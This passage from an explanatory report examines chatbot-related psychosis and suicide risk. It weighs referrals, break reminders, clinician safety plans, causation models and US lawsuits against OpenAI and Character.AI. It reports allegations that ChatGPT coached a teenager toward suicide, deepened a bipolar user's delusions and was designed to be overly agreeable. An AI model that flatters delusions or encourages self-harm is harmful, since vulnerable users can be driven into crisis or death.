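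Referral also works poorly for delusions. Someone who believes he has discovered a new branch of mathematics doesn't think he needs a helpline, and the chatbot may not detect anything in his messages that calls for one. A person who needs help may take a helpline number as a refusal to listen, particularly if the conversation then stops.

Breaks reduce use, which matters if vulnerable users come to harm because they spend more time with the chatbot. SB 243 required a reminder every three hours for minors, and JCOTS suggests one every two hours for everyone. A reminder for everyone would have reached Torres during his 16-hour days, but he could have dismissed it. A limit that ends the conversation would do more, partly because models such as GPT-5.4 behave worse as a conversation gets longer. The limit might help less if the chatbot can draw on the old conversation in a new one.

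There is little evidence for time limits. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, two weeks without AI assistants reduced loneliness slightly, but stopping use for two weeks is a much larger change than getting a reminder. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. If that pattern is general, limiting use would treat a symptom of poor mental health. It could also take away company from people who have no one else to talk to at night.

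### What clinics can do

Psychiatrists can direct help to vulnerable people more accurately than a company can, because they know their patients' histories. In *Delusions by design*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) recommend that clinicians routinely ask about AI use and work out a digital safety plan with each patient who needs one. They also propose "digital advance statements", which instruct the chatbot to follow a patient's relapse-prevention plan. For example, a patient could, while well, ask the chatbot not to encourage talk of a special mission and to suggest calling his sister if he mentions that he has stopped sleeping.

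An advance statement avoids secret profiling because the patient chooses what to disclose. But nobody has tested whether it works, and a patient who becomes manic may delete it or switch to another chatbot. The company would also hold sensitive medical information.

Time spent with a chatbot is not enough to identify people at risk. Nagata and colleagues suggest that clinicians also ask adolescents why they use AI and whether they depend on it emotionally. A student who spends four hours on homework with a chatbot may be at less risk than one who spends 40 minutes asking it whether his friends are plotting against him.

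Clinics can sometimes reduce vulnerability, for example by treating insomnia. In the interactive example, removing the vulnerability of all 50,000 vulnerable users would prevent 27 cases, more than the 20 that a targeted fix to the model would prevent. But doctors can't remove most vulnerabilities, and many people at risk have never seen a psychiatrist. Most of the Vanderbilt patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use were in their first episode, so screening existing psychiatric patients would have missed many of them. Screening the general population would reach more people, but it would also tell many people who will never become ill that they are at risk of psychosis.

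### Does a prior illness reduce the model's share?

When a vulnerable user comes to harm, we can sometimes divide the responsibility between the illness and the chatbot. The invented risk figures illustrate when this works.

| Share of cases preventable among vulnerable users of the harmful model | If the causes interact | If the causes add up |
|---|---|---|
| By fixing the model | 40 of 60 (67%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
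| By removing the vulnerability | 54 of 60 (90%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Sum of the two shares | 157% | 92% |

If the causes add up, the share of cases due to the illness, the share due to the chatbot and the 8% that would occur anyway total 100%, so a larger share for the illness leaves a smaller one for the chatbot. If the causes interact, the same case can count toward both shares, so a large share for the illness doesn't reduce the chatbot's.

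The choice between the additive and interactive models could decide a vulnerable user's lawsuit. In American civil cases, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. If the chatbot never protects anyone, the chance that a vulnerable user who was harmed would have stayed well with a better chatbot is 67% in the interactive example and 17% in the additive one. For a user who isn't vulnerable, it is 67% in both, so the choice wouldn't affect their case. Real courts don't have these risk figures and will rely mainly on the facts about the individual.

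Under the eggshell skull rule in injury law, someone who wrongfully strikes a person with an unusually thin skull must pay for the whole injury, even if an ordinary person would have had only a bruise. By this reasoning, a company could not reduce what it owes merely because a healthier user would have been harmed less.

The rule only concerns how much a defendant owes, so the plaintiff must first prove that the company did something wrong or sold a defective product, and that this caused harm. A defendant generally doesn't have to pay for harm that the earlier illness would have caused anyway. If the plaintiff would have become delusional anyway and the chatbot only became the subject of the delusion, the rule would not help. Courts also differ on how far the rule covers purely psychological harm.

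### What the two sides say in current lawsuits

Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old son to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied ChatGPT caused his death. OpenAI said Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else, including Adam himself for violating its terms of use (Claims Journal, 2025).

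These are each side's allegations, not a court's findings. OpenAI's account of his history, if correct, shows that he was vulnerable. But neither that history nor harmful replies in the transcript would prove whether he would still have died if the chatbot had behaved differently. If the chatbot did urge him more than 100 times to seek help, those referrals were not enough to protect him.

Some plaintiffs make their vulnerability part of the claim. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that, because it lacked safeguards, ChatGPT drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. On this argument, the company should have taken more care because of his illness. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million users show signs of severe distress,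 so it would be hard for the company to argue that it could not have foreseen such users.

Companies can also argue that the chatbot use was itself a symptom. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist interviewed in *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, 2026), expects this to be their first line of defense in cases about psychiatric illness. Carlbring and Andersson's view of AI psychosis as an old illness with new content would support this defense. Simpson thinks experts will have to argue about causation case by case because there is so little research on how chatbots affect mental health.

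Courts have not settled the basic questions of liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, so strict liability for defective products may not apply to chatbots. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a suit against Character.AI over a user's suicide proceed on claims including product liability and wrongful death. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. Scroll.in points out that causation is particularly difficult to prove in suicide cases.

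State governments may avoid much of this difficulty. On October 14, 2026, eight states filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company violated consumer protection laws by designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and misleading consumers about its safety. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections, parental controls and break reminders, and that it will keep strengthening its safeguards. A state that sues over deceptive claims generally doesn't have to prove that the product made a particular person ill, so users' psychiatric histories should matter less. The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works.
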